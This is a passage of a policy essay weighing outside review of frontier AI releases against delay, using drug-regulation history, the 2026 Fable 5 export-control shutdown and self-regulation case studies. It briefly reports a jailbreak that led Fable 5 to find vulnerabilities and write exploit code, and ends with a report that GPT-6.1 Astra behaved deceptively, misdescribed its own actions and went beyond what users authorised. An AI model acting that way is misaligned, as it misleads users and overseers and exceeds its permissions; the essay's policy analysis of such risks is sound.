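Wardell, a pharmacologist, listed the drugs that reached Britain and the United States between 1962 and 1971 and examined the medical evidence on each. He concluded that American patients had lost more from their country's caution than they had gained. The delay in drugs reaching the United States after Britain became known as the "drug lag".

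At first, the FDA denied that there was a significant lag. Henry Simmons, who ran its Bureau of Drugs, testified at the Nelson hearings that he knew of no important foreign drug "known to be safe and effective" for which Americans lacked a good alternative. Seidman noted that this was nearly circular, because the FDA counted a drug as known to be safe and effective only if the evidence met its own standard for approval.

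Heart drugs were the clearest case. The FDA approved no new ones between 1968 and 1972, and staff told Seidman that one official who could block them distrusted the companies and believed doctors already had enough drugs. American doctors could prescribe the beta-blocker propranolol, but not practolol or oxprenolol, which some patients with asthma or heart failure could tolerate better. In 1974 Richard Crout, who had succeeded Simmons, withdrew the agency's earlier denial and called any lag in important drugs an inevitable result of the legal standards for safety and effectiveness. By then the FDA had removed some of the bottlenecks, and Wardell told senators that the agency had improved markedly.

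Practolol, one of the drugs that critics had used to show the harm done by delay, also shows why the caution existed. After it went on sale in Britain, doctors found that it could cause serious eye damage, and its maker withdrew it from general use in the mid-1970s.

### Buying speed

Congress passed the Prescription Drug User Fee Act in 1992 to reduce the delay. Companies would pay fees so that the FDA could hire more reviewers, and in return the agency would work to deadlines. By 2008 it aimed to decide on 90 percent of applications within ten months, or six months for priority drugs. According to the KFF Health News article *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*, the average review time fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 in 2001. Much of the old delay evidently came from how the FDA staffed and ran its reviews, which Congress could change without lowering the legal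 standard.

Faster drug review may have missed some safety problems. A 2008 study in the New England Journal of Medicine by Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn found more safety problems among drugs approved shortly before a deadline than among others. FDA officials disputed the analysis, and Carpenter admitted errors in the data but kept the conclusion. His corrected figures, reported in Fierce Healthcare's *Revised study still finds FDA approval rush may cause harm*, cover approvals from 1993 to 2005. Severe safety problems emerged for 15 percent of the 88 drugs approved near a deadline and 5 percent of the 226 others. These percentages represent only about 13 and 11 drugs, so reclassifying a few cases could change the result considerably.

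*The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, a longer follow-up by Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012), found the same pattern. Approvals piled up just before deadlines, and the drugs approved then later had more withdrawals, severe warnings and safety alerts. The FDA's advisory committee records suggested that this happened because reviewers under time pressure cut short the final discussions about labels and risk. Economists at the FDA disagreed again. In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli cleaned the data, added factors they thought the earlier analysis had left out, and no longer found a statistically significant effect.

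Rushing probably does make review worse, though the size of the effect is uncertain. Cohen, Gurun and Li (2021), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, found that drug regulators also rush before informal deadlines such as the end of the year. About 20 percent of approvals come in December, more than twice an even monthly share, and the drugs approved in these surges have more adverse outcomes. Difficult drugs may take longer to review, and so reach a decision near a formal deadline more often, but it is hard to see why they would also tend to be ready just before the holidays.

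Mulligan calculates that accelerated approval of Covid-19 vaccines in 2020 had unprecedented net benefits, because it improved health and changed the course of the whole economy. But the manufacturers still tested the main vaccines on tens of thousands of volunteers before the FDA authorised them, so the episode strongly supports funding quick review and gives less support to skipping review.

Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, point out that the main cost of approval systems is the experiments a company must run beforehand, and that the agency's own decision costs much less. A regulator usually demands more evidence than the company would, so the company tests more. A deadline for officials would not shorten those tests. The extra testing accounts for part of the delay, but it is also the main reason to expect a better product.

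### Is a laboratory test a product?

Medical laboratories recently fought the FDA over the same questions and won. The dispute was about laboratory-developed tests, which a single laboratory designs and runs, such as a genetic test for cancer risk. The FDA has claimed authority over these tests since Congress gave it power over medical devices in 1976, but for decades it mostly chose not to use it.

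The laboratories already faced some outside review. Under a 1988 law known as CLIA, inspectors check a laboratory's staff, procedures and accuracy, but not whether a test's results are medically meaningful. So a laboratory can read a gene correctly, pass its inspections and still be wrong about what the gene means for the patient.

In May 2024 the FDA issued a rule that would have brought the tests under its device requirements in stages over four years. Its central change extended the definition of a diagnostic product to cases where "the manufacturer of these products is a laboratory". The FDA argued that tests once made for a local hospital's patients had become national businesses, and that inaccurate ones led doctors to choose the wrong treatment. It planned to exempt from approval most existing tests, tests that New York State had approved, and some that hospitals ran for their own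 patients when nothing else was available.

The laboratories replied that a test is a medical service, not a device, because nobody sells the test itself. Trained professionals carry out a procedure and report what they find to the doctor, much as a radiologist does after reading a scan. The laboratories also argued that review would make testing worse. They often adjust their tests as the science changes, and they warned that waiting for the FDA would slow these improvements and that small hospital laboratories would drop tests for rare diseases. The FDA estimated that there were about 80,000 existing tests at nearly 1,200 laboratories and that compliance would cost more than $1 billion a year, but it expected the benefits to be larger.

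Both sides could cite the start of the Covid-19 pandemic. In February 2020 the government's own test kits had a fault, but university and hospital laboratories could not use their tests on patients without emergency authorisation from the FDA. The agency did not let them start before authorisation until 29 February, when the virus had been spreading for weeks. This is a strong example of the harmful delay that critics of review warn about. But many laboratories were less ready than they thought. FDA officials later reported that 82 of the first 125 applications from laboratories had problems with the test's design or with the evidence that it worked.

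The American Clinical Laboratory Association, a trade group, and the Association for Molecular Pathology, a professional society, sued over the FDA's rule. On 31 March 2025 Judge Sean Jordan, of the federal district court in eastern Texas, struck down the whole rule. He reasoned that the law defines devices as physical articles, such as instruments and machines, while a laboratory test is a professional service. He also took Congress's passage of a separate law for laboratories, CLIA, as a sign that it had not given the FDA authority over these tests. A 2024 Supreme Court decision had ended judges' deference to agencies' readings of unclear statutes, so he gave little weight to the FDA's long-held view of its own powers. The government did not appeal, and in September 2025 the FDA formally restored the old definition.

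Judge Jordan ruled on who had authority over the tests and did not have to decide whether review would have made them better or worse. Because the rule never took full effect, nobody can measure its effect on the tests. Congress could still give the FDA authority over them, but a bill to do so failed in 2022.

### Software that advises doctors

The FDA has been easing its review of some medical AI, though no court has ordered it to. In 2016 Congress exempted certain software that supports a health professional's decisions. To qualify, the software must not analyse medical images or signals, and the professional must be able to examine the basis for its recommendation instead of relying mainly on the software.

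In 2022 guidance, the FDA read this exemption narrowly. Software that gave a doctor a list of options could qualify, but software that gave one specific recommendation generally counted as a device. The Clinical Decision Support Coalition, an industry group, petitioned the agency in February 2023 to withdraw the guidance. The industry had a point, because a developer whose software had found one sensible treatment could avoid review by also listing worse ones, and it is hard to see how that would help a patient.

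The FDA relaxed its position in January 2026, saying in new guidance that it would not enforce the device rules against software that gives a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Software that reads scans or advises patients directly on their treatment stayed under review. The FDA can tighten its guidance again without asking Congress, so the industry did not get a new right.

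The exemption depends on doctors checking the advice. This is reasonable for a drug dose that a doctor can look up, but much less so for a complicated prediction in a busy clinic. In surgery, doctors may have only seconds to decide.

*Who Should Govern Surgical AI?* (Singer, 2026) goes further, proposing no central gatekeeper even for surgical robots. Singer, a surgeon at the libertarian Cato Institute, would instead rely on clear liability, strict rules against misrepresentation, and private evaluators who inform patients but cannot block a product. Manufacturers would be liable for defects in their systems, and surgeons for the decisions they actually control. This would avoid delay and leave room for individual judgement.

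The older drug market gives some reason for doubt. Patients could not judge a drug themselves, and doctors relied heavily on information from the manufacturers. Seidman cites testimony that drug companies made broader claims and disclosed fewer hazards in Latin America, where the rules were looser, than in the United States. Lawsuits and concern for their reputations had not stopped them. Singer's disclosure rules would deal with part of this problem, but someone would still have to check whether the disclosures were true.

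### Delay and cyber defence

The claim that review harms quality is most urgent for frontier models that can find flaws in software. Defenders can use such a model to find and repair a weakness before anyone attacks. If a review holds back the model, the weakness stays unrepaired, and attackers may get a similar model from a country or company that does not wait. On this view, the delay itself is dangerous because defenders lose a lead they cannot easily regain.

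This is a good argument against withholding a model from everybody but a much weaker one for releasing it to everybody. Attackers would get the model on the same day as defenders, and they need to find only one hole, while defenders have to install every patch. Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos shows that a developer can withhold a model from the public and still give it to selected defenders.

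Such an arrangement has drawbacks. A large bank is more likely to be on the list than a rural hospital or the volunteers who maintain widely used free software. The June executive order's voluntary window also comes before a model goes to "trusted partners", so a full month of testing could delay the people who are supposed to get a head start. A reviewer could avoid most of this delay by letting vetted defenders use the model while the tests are running.

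### A worked example

The two sides' disagreements fit into one inequality. Review pays when

p × d × H > B × T + W

Here p is the chance that a model has a serious flaw, d is the chance that review finds it, and H is the harm the flaw would do. B is the benefit lost per day of delay, T is the number of days, and W is the expected loss from refusing good models. The formula assumes the developer fixes any flaw the reviewer finds.

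Every input in the table is invented. The middle column describes a borderline case, and the others show what a supporter and an opponent of review might assume about the same model.

| Input | Borderline case | Supporter | Opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| p, chance of a serious flaw | 1% | 2% | 0.5% |
| d, chance that review finds it | 50% | 60% | 20% |
| H, harm | $20 billion | $50 billion | $5 billion |
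| B, benefit lost per day | $3 million | $2 million | $10 million |
| T, days of delay | 30 | 10 | 60 |
| W, cost of wrong refusals | $5 million | $5 million | $50 million |
| **Harm avoided (p × d × H)** | **$100 million** | **$600 million** | **$5 million** |
| **Cost of review (B × T + W)** | **$95 million** | **$25 million** | **$650 million** |

The supporter finds that review is worth 24 times its cost, and the opponent finds that it costs 130 times what it is worth, though none of the assumptions is absurd. Most of the gap comes from multiplying several moderate disagreements together.

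The size of the harm and the chance of a flaw are the hardest to agree on. Drug regulators can draw on decades of data from trials and injuries, but the disasters that frontier AI laws are meant to prevent are rare or have never happened. People whose estimates of the harm differ by a factor of ten therefore have little data to resolve the disagreement.

The benefit lost per day, B, is easier to argue about. Users who wait for a new model still have the old one, so B is only the difference between the two. Senator Nelson made the same point about drugs when he asked whether Americans had a "viable alternative" to the ones sold abroad. Over a month, the difference may be small for most office work, but it could be very large for a hospital trying to fix a security flaw in its network.

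T should include only the days that review adds. Frontier developers already test their models before release, and if 20 of the 30 days in the borderline case would have gone on the company's own tests anyway, the delay falls to 10 days and the cost of review to $35 million. Companies that attribute the whole testing period to regulation overstate the delay. Supporters understate it if they count only the days the regulator takes to decide, since a stricter standard can also lengthen the tests.

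The disputed research on drug deadlines suggests that reducing T may also reduce d. Suppose a deadline cuts the borderline review from 30 days to 15, which lowers its cost to $50 million. If reviewers still catch 40 percent of serious flaws, they prevent $80 million of harm, and the deadline is a clear improvement. If they catch only 25 percent, they prevent $50 million, and the review breaks even. Hiring more reviewers, as Congress did with the user fees, can reduce T with less damage to d.

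The inequality leaves out the cost of the tests, which belongs on the right-hand side. It also covers only models that reach a reviewer. Peltzman's estimate depended partly on drugs that companies never developed because approval had become too expensive, and an AI developer might likewise abandon a useful model. However, a developer that expects a serious examination may fix problems before the review begins, and the reviewer's records would not show this benefit.

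The answer also depends on whether a developer can withdraw a model after release. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can withdraw it when a flaw appears, which limits H. It can't do this with an open-weight model, so H is larger and the same 30 days of review would be easier to justify.

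## Would outside review give the state too much power?

American doctors in the 1970s feared a "health czar" who never appeared. AI companies have a stronger example of state power to cite, because in June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to take its two newest models offline.

The argument that outside review would give the state too much power combines three fears. Officials may use their power over releases to reward friendly firms and punish hostile ones. A voluntary scheme may turn into a compulsory one. And because a chatbot mostly produces text, an official who can block a model for helping to build weapons may be tempted to block it for the political views in its output too.

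Drug review became stricter over time, but 24 years passed between the laws of 1938 and 1962, and Congress made the change openly. In AI, a compulsory order came only ten days after a voluntary scheme.

### The Fable 5 shutdown

President Trump's executive order of 2 June set a review window of 30 days. In May the White House had shelved a stricter draft with a 90-day window, according to AI Central's *Free to Build*. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Spencer Fane, points out that the final order expressly disclaimed any mandatory licence or permit.

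On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of one model. Fable 5, for the general public, had filters meant to stop people using it to find or exploit software flaws. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of partners, for defensive work. The US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private testers had all tried to defeat Fable's safeguards before the launch, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The Miami Herald cited a person close to the company who said the government had also approved the release.

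Three days later Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick imposed export controls, which are normally used to keep sensitive goods and technology from foreign buyers. He sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter, which lets the department require a licence from a single company immediately, without making a public rule. Anthropic now needed a licence before any foreign national could use either model, even if that person was in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls this use of export controls unprecedented.

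The government acted after Amazon researchers reported a "jailbreak", a way of getting round a model's safeguards. They had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. The letter gave no details of this concern. The formal reason it gave was the risk that foreign military intelligence services would use the models. But Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that Commerce never explained which military-intelligence uses the models made possible.

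Anthropic obeyed the order but objected to it. The company said the jailbreak was narrow and had turned up only minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. It argued that recalling every model with a fault like this would essentially stop new releases across the industry. Anthropic still wanted the government to be able to block unsafe models, but through a process set out in law and based on technical facts.

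In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official said that Anthropic had not taken the request to fix the problem seriously enough. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, similarly said that the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and turned to export controls only when the company refused. But a source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that the company had never refused to fix anything, and that officials had given no details in their first call, only a request to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes.

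Some observers thought Anthropic had brought this on itself by saying publicly that an earlier Mythos model was too dangerous to release broadly. Peter Girnus, a security researcher quoted in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026), said that if a company describes its product as a munition, a government will eventually agree.

Outsiders cannot settle how each side behaved on the phone, but there is some evidence on how serious the jailbreak was. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that when the company gave the same tasks to other models, many weaker ones found the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested could write the exploit code, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had an obvious interest in these results, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives also signed an open letter calling the threat overstated, according to Spencer Fane. Officials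 told Fox Business of a far worse flaw that opened up the full cyber abilities of Mythos. If they were right, leaving the model online for even a few hours was risky.

The government's standard for acting remained unclear. On 18 June four members of the House, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether the department had tested other models against the same standard, what Anthropic would have to do to get the controls lifted, and who in the administration would decide (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026).

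### The terms of the truce

On 26 June Lutnick let more than 100 approved organisations use Mythos 5 again, while Fable 5 stayed offline. On 30 June he lifted the controls on both. His letter recorded three commitments by Anthropic: to look for and deal with security risks, to work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and to report malicious activity. He reserved the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments. Spencer Fane notes that he set no criteria for doing so and offered no hearing or appeal.

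Anthropic also trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique in over 99 percent of cases, but it blocks harmless coding requests more often too. The company says Commerce's researchers at CAISI had tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Anthropic promised to expand the government's early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to provide staff and computing power for joint research.

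Anthropic had offered much of this help before, and the executive order still called early access voluntary. But the company was now making the offer to a department that could take its models down again. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, pointed out that Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and an open fight with the administration could have spoiled the sale.

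### OpenAI's approved partners

OpenAI's experience is better evidence that a voluntary scheme can become compulsory in practice, since the government did not need an order to limit a release. On 26 June the company announced its GPT-5.6 models, including the flagship Sol, but gave them only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. There were about 20, according to The Next Web's *Silicon Valley backed Trump to kill AI regulation* (2026). In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI said that it had limited the launch at the government's request and that this should not become the long-term default, partly because it kept the best tools from people defending computer networks.

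The wider release followed within weeks, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the process very productive. But the White House said it had neither approved nor disapproved the release, according to Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation*. If that is true, no official was responsible for the delay, and OpenAI had no decision to appeal.

The American arrangement was stricter in practice than Europe's and had fewer rules, although one senior AI executive told Politico that the industry now faced "a de facto European-style licensing regime". In Europe, developers need no prior approval, and the law states when officials may step in.

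Paul Lekas of the Software and Information Industry Association, which represents leading AI companies, asked for "a formal process" in place of one-off licences. Many in the industry had backed Trump because they expected him to leave AI alone. The Next Web reported that some were now afraid even to ask the White House for clarity, in case it responded with export controls.

Saif Khan, a Commerce Department adviser under President Biden, said the new approach would hurt companies far more than anything Biden had planned. He was hardly neutral, and his description of "an almost complete moratorium" on releases looks exaggerated now that both companies' models have gone on general sale. Dean Ball, who wrote the Trump administration's AI Action Plan and was about to join OpenAI, thought the government had entirely legitimate concerns but was probably overreacting to them.

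### The Pentagon's blacklist

Anthropic had reason to suspect that the June order was personal. It had held a $200 million Pentagon contract but refused to let the military use its model, Claude, for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon insisted on being free to use Claude for any lawful purpose. In March 2026, after talks broke down, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the Pentagon then ordered its offices to remove the company's products within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in defence work.

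Any customer can turn down a supplier whose terms it dislikes. The designation went further by restricting what other companies could use and by labelling an American firm a security threat for openly refusing certain work.

Two courts have disagreed about whether this was legal. In August a federal judge in California struck down one designation. She found that it did not fit the statute and that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for speaking publicly about AI policy, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The law behind that designation covers anyone who may "manipulate" a product, and the majority held that building restrictions into Claude through training counted as manipulation, even without bad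 intent.

The majority also found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, writing that under the majority's reading a contractor must accept the Secretary's demands or risk being "designated a national security threat" (quoted in MeriTalk, *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*). In October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. On 18 November, with the designation still in force, the government urged the judges to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

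This history makes it harder to accept the stated reason for the June order. Rozenshtein noted that Hegseth publicly celebrated the export controls as proof that the Pentagon had been right to throw Anthropic out, and that the government reportedly had no plans to impose them on other models with similar cyber abilities. But two weeks later the administration also held back OpenAI, which had no similar dispute with it, so revenge is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The administration still treated the two companies very differently, as OpenAI negotiated a limited launch while Anthropic lost a product already on sale.

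### What a statute would change

Opponents of licensing can fairly say that officials behaved much as they had predicted. A department acted against one company on disputed evidence, using an untried legal theory, and then negotiated the terms of the company's return in private. Giving such officials permanent power over every release looks unwise.

Supporters of legislation reply that all this happened without a licensing law. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, argued that even if the shutdown was justified, the government had improvised it from powers designed for other purposes and had given the company no due process. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* similarly called the result the worst version of a licensing regime because it was arbitrary and came after release. According to Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold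 Before Models Can Be Halted*, Trump wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. People who distrust officials have good reason to want guardrails that don't depend on who is president.

The doubtful legal basis of the June order supports this reply. Commerce had published three opinions since 2009 indicating that using software over the internet is not an export. In January the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests its members thought the department lacked this power. A customer of Anthropic with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, and Lutnick lifted the controls a week later. A short shutdown can easily end before a court decides whether it was lawful, so the weakness of the government's legal authority does not protect a company much while its product is offline.

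The FRONTIER Act's emergency power shows what a written version might look like. The table compares the June controls with the conditions in the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026).

| Safeguard | Fable 5 controls, June 2026 | FRONTIER Act emergency order | Fear it mainly addresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written grounds | Risk of foreign military-intelligence use, with no details | The order must state its basis; a final order needs a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk | Punishing firms; control over speech |
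| Chance to fix the problem | Disputed | Required, unless the danger is too urgent | Punishing firms |
| Conditions for lifting | None published at the start | Stated in the order; the Secretary must lift it once they are met | Punishing firms |
| Time limit | None | 45 days for a provisional order; 90 days for a final one, renewable only on a fresh finding | Temporary controls becoming permanent |
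| Appeal | No procedure in the letter | A fast hearing at which the Secretary must justify the order, then the federal courts | Punishing firms |
| Limit on other powers | None | No other federal route to restrict a model on the same grounds | A voluntary scheme becoming compulsory |

The FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophic risk might have mattered most in June. Under that definition, a catastrophic risk from a weapon must involve help that is "not otherwise publicly available". Anthropic's main objection was that other public models could do the same thing. In June this was only an argument in a press statement, but under the Act it would have been a legal defence that Lutnick had to answer at a hearing.

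The time limits would have helped less. A provisional order could last 45 days, longer than the 18 days Anthropic's models were offline. The Secretary could also skip the notice and the chance to fix the problem by declaring the danger too urgent to wait, and an official in Lutnick's position probably would have done so. A company could therefore win its case and still lose more than a month of sales.

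### Favouritism

Requiring written grounds and a hearing makes it harder for officials to punish a company, but does little to stop them from sparing one they favour. An emergency power doesn't oblige the Secretary to use it against a favoured firm whose model is just as dangerous. Routine testing of every model above a threshold is a better answer because officials don't choose whom to examine. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had proposed this shortly before the shutdown in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which called for outside tests of every large model for four specific risks, a government power to block those that failed, and protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions".

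The FRONTIER Act would partly address this by requiring the largest developers' licensed assessors to tell the Secretary within 72 hours of finding an imminent catastrophic risk. The Secretary could still do nothing, but the warning would be on record.

Anthropic circulated a stricter safeguard in a draft bill that became public in October. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington to suspend a model, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*. A judge with life tenure has less reason to fear or please the president than a cabinet secretary does. But a judge may need days to understand technical evidence about an attack that could start within hours. Anthropic would also be writing the conditions for its own suspension, and its harm threshold, similar to California's, would rule out action against many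 lesser harms.

An ordinary licence needs a different safeguard because the official who controls it can hurt a company simply by not answering, whereas suspending a model requires an official to issue an order and defend it. The FDA's long halt on new heart drugs, which its staff partly blamed on one distrustful official, shows how this can happen. A rule allowing a model's release unless the agency objects by a fixed date, like the American drug law before 1962, would stop officials from blocking a release by not responding. It could also lead to rushed decisions, as deadlines for drug reviews may have done.

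### From voluntary to compulsory

A new statute does not by itself remove older powers, so if Congress created an emergency power without changing export controls, officials could use whichever was more convenient. The FRONTIER Act tries to prevent this by making its procedure the only way for any federal official to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. But Lutnick's letter cited military-intelligence use, and a later Secretary could argue that this is a different ground from catastrophic risk. Anthropic's draft would close the gap by barring every other department, agency and officer from suspending a model at all.

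These provisions also work only against formal orders. OpenAI limited its launch because the government asked, and a company in that position has no order to challenge at a hearing. It could refuse, but after Fable 5 it would have to consider how the government might respond. The FRONTIER Act would send every emergency order to Congress. A similar duty to report informal requests to delay or restrict a release would at least show how often officials make them.

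### Control over speech

The fear about speech has less evidence behind it. The filter that Anthropic added in June changed what Fable 5 would answer, but only on cybersecurity. Still, Lutnick described the talks as ensuring the model's "alignment" with US interests, a phrase that could cover a great deal. Sacks had earlier attacked Anthropic as "woke" and "leftist". An official with those views and broad power to refuse releases could press a company to change its model's political answers without issuing an order.

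Politicians in both parties have taken the danger seriously. The White House's March 2026 legislative framework would forbid the government from coercing companies into altering AI-generated content (Lennett, 2026, *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation*). A bipartisan House draft in June included a study of official pressure on AI firms and of censorship (Hendrix, 2026, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*).

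A short list of harms that reviewers may test for is the most useful protection against state overreach, whatever free-speech law turns out to allow. A reviewer who may ask only whether a model helps to make weapons, carries out cyberattacks or escapes control has no reason to test its opinions about immigration. The FRONTIER Act also excludes harm from information that is already publicly accessible. Europe's rules are more open to this objection because they include large-scale manipulation among the risks that developers must assess, and someone has to decide when persuasion becomes manipulation. A narrower list would leave some real harms to other laws, but a court could much more easily see when an official had gone beyond it.

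## Is a company's own review enough?

People who don't trust officials with a veto over new models usually want the developer to decide. A developer knows its model better than anyone else because its staff chose the training data, observed its training and can test versions that outsiders will never see. Thomas (2026), in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, opposes letting the labs regulate themselves. But he concedes that much of what a regulator would need to know is proprietary or known only to insiders, and that government pay and hiring rules make it hard to recruit people who could interpret it.

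Developers have a lot to lose, since one disaster could bring ruinous lawsuits and drive customers to a rival. They already run tests, which an outsider might only repeat. OpenAI and others in Silicon Valley argued for self-regulation when they opposed California's SB 1047, according to Caputo's *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation* (2024). In September 2026, Google DeepMind and Anthropic took a more moderate position, asking for industry-led practices that would develop alongside government oversight, according to Borak's *Developers push for industry-led EU safety rules for frontier AI* (2026).

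Hardly anyone disputes that developers know more about their systems than outside reviewers do. People disagree about what developers do with that knowledge when acting on it costs money, and some measurements from older industries bear on that question.

### The chemical industry's promise

In December 1984 a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The plant belonged to a subsidiary of the American company Union Carbide, and the disaster badly damaged public trust in the chemical industry. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the main US trade body, responded with Responsible Care, a program that required members to adopt codes of practice covering areas such as pollution and plant safety. Members assessed their own progress. The association could expel a company that ignored the codes, but in the program's first decade it relied on peer pressure.

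In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested whether the program reduced its members' pollution. They followed chemical companies from 1987 to 1996, using a federal inventory in which plants report how much of each listed chemical they release. They weighted the chemicals by toxicity and compared each plant's releases with the amount expected for its size and line of business, because members tended to be large companies in more polluting lines of business.

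Members of Responsible Care did not improve faster than non-members after the program began, and some evidence suggested they improved more slowly. King and Lenox blamed the lack of penalties, because a company could benefit from the program's reputation without improving. But if the program also pushed non-members to clean up, comparing the two groups would not measure that effect.

Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger later found mixed effects in two 2013 papers. In *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* they estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted air pollution by about 16 percent compared with similar plants. In *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* they found that membership cut accidents by about 69 percent. Both estimates depend on statistical corrections for which companies chose to join, so the exact figures are uncertain.

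A plausible explanation for the difference is that an explosion wrecks the company's own plant and kills its own workers, while pollution spreads to people outside the company. If that is right, self-review works tolerably well when the harm falls on the company and badly when it falls on outsiders.

### Auditors in Gujarat

Outside auditing, an obvious remedy for the limits of a company's own review, achieved very little in the Indian state of Gujarat while factories hired the auditors. The state required plants with a high potential to pollute to commission a yearly audit from a private firm, which measured emissions and reported them to the regulator. Each plant chose and paid its auditor.

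*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment that the researchers ran with the regulator on 473 plants. About half kept the old system. For the rest, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool, and sent engineers to repeat a random sample of the measurements. In the second year, these auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

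Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants broke the limit for particulates, a form of air pollution. The researchers took their own measurements and found that 59 percent did. Many of the false readings were just below the legal limit, which is hard to explain as carelessness.

Auditors under the new system were about 80 percent less likely to falsely report a plant as compliant. The plants then cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, or roughly a fifth of the typical spread between plants. Most of the cut came from the worst polluters, which had the most reason to fear the regulator. Auditors who worked under both systems at once reported more truthfully when the plant was not paying them. The old system therefore failed mainly because of its incentives, and replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones would not have been enough.

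The experiment changed several things at once, so it cannot show how much each contributed. Auditing plants in Gujarat was also easier than assessing a frontier model, because an engineer can return to a chimney and measure its emissions again.

### Boeing's authorized representatives

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets aircraft manufacturers' own employees do much of its certification work. At Boeing, these employees, called authorized representatives, judged on the FAA's behalf whether parts of a new aircraft met the rules. They had both the expertise that defenders of internal review emphasise and a formal duty to the public.

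Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a false reading from a single sensor. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure investigated for 18 months and published its findings in *The Design, Development and Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020).

The committee found that Boeing had known since 2012 that one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly in a simulator. The pilot called the result catastrophic. Pilots were usually assumed, in certification, to react within four seconds. Boeing did not report the test result to the FAA, although some of its authorized representatives knew about it.

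Boeing had a commercial reason to play down MCAS. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if pilots needed simulator training for the new model, and calling the software a major new function might have triggered that training. Like doctors reviewing colleagues who send them patients, the representatives depended on the people they were supposed to judge. In a 2016 internal survey, 39 percent of respondents reported undue pressure, and 29 percent worried about the consequences of reporting it.

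These events count heavily against the argument that a company will be careful because it has the most to lose. The crashes cost Boeing more than $20 billion, and U.S. airlines could not fly the aircraft for 20 months. The prospect of such losses had not changed the earlier decisions. Managers were weighing the certain cost of a delay against a disaster that probably seemed remote.

The committee also criticised the FAA, whose managers had sometimes sided with Boeing against the agency's own engineers. After the first crash, FAA staff estimated that the fleet could suffer 15 more fatal accidents over its lifetime if nobody fixed the software, yet the agency let the planes keep flying. Congress later kept delegation, since the FAA could hardly have replaced Boeing's engineers, but required the agency to approve each representative and prohibited the company from interfering with their work.

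### The model OpenAI shelved

AI companies can point to a case where internal review worked. In September 2026 OpenAI dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October because of its own tests. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor and sometimes described its own actions inaccurately. It also tended to go beyond what users had authorised without checking first.

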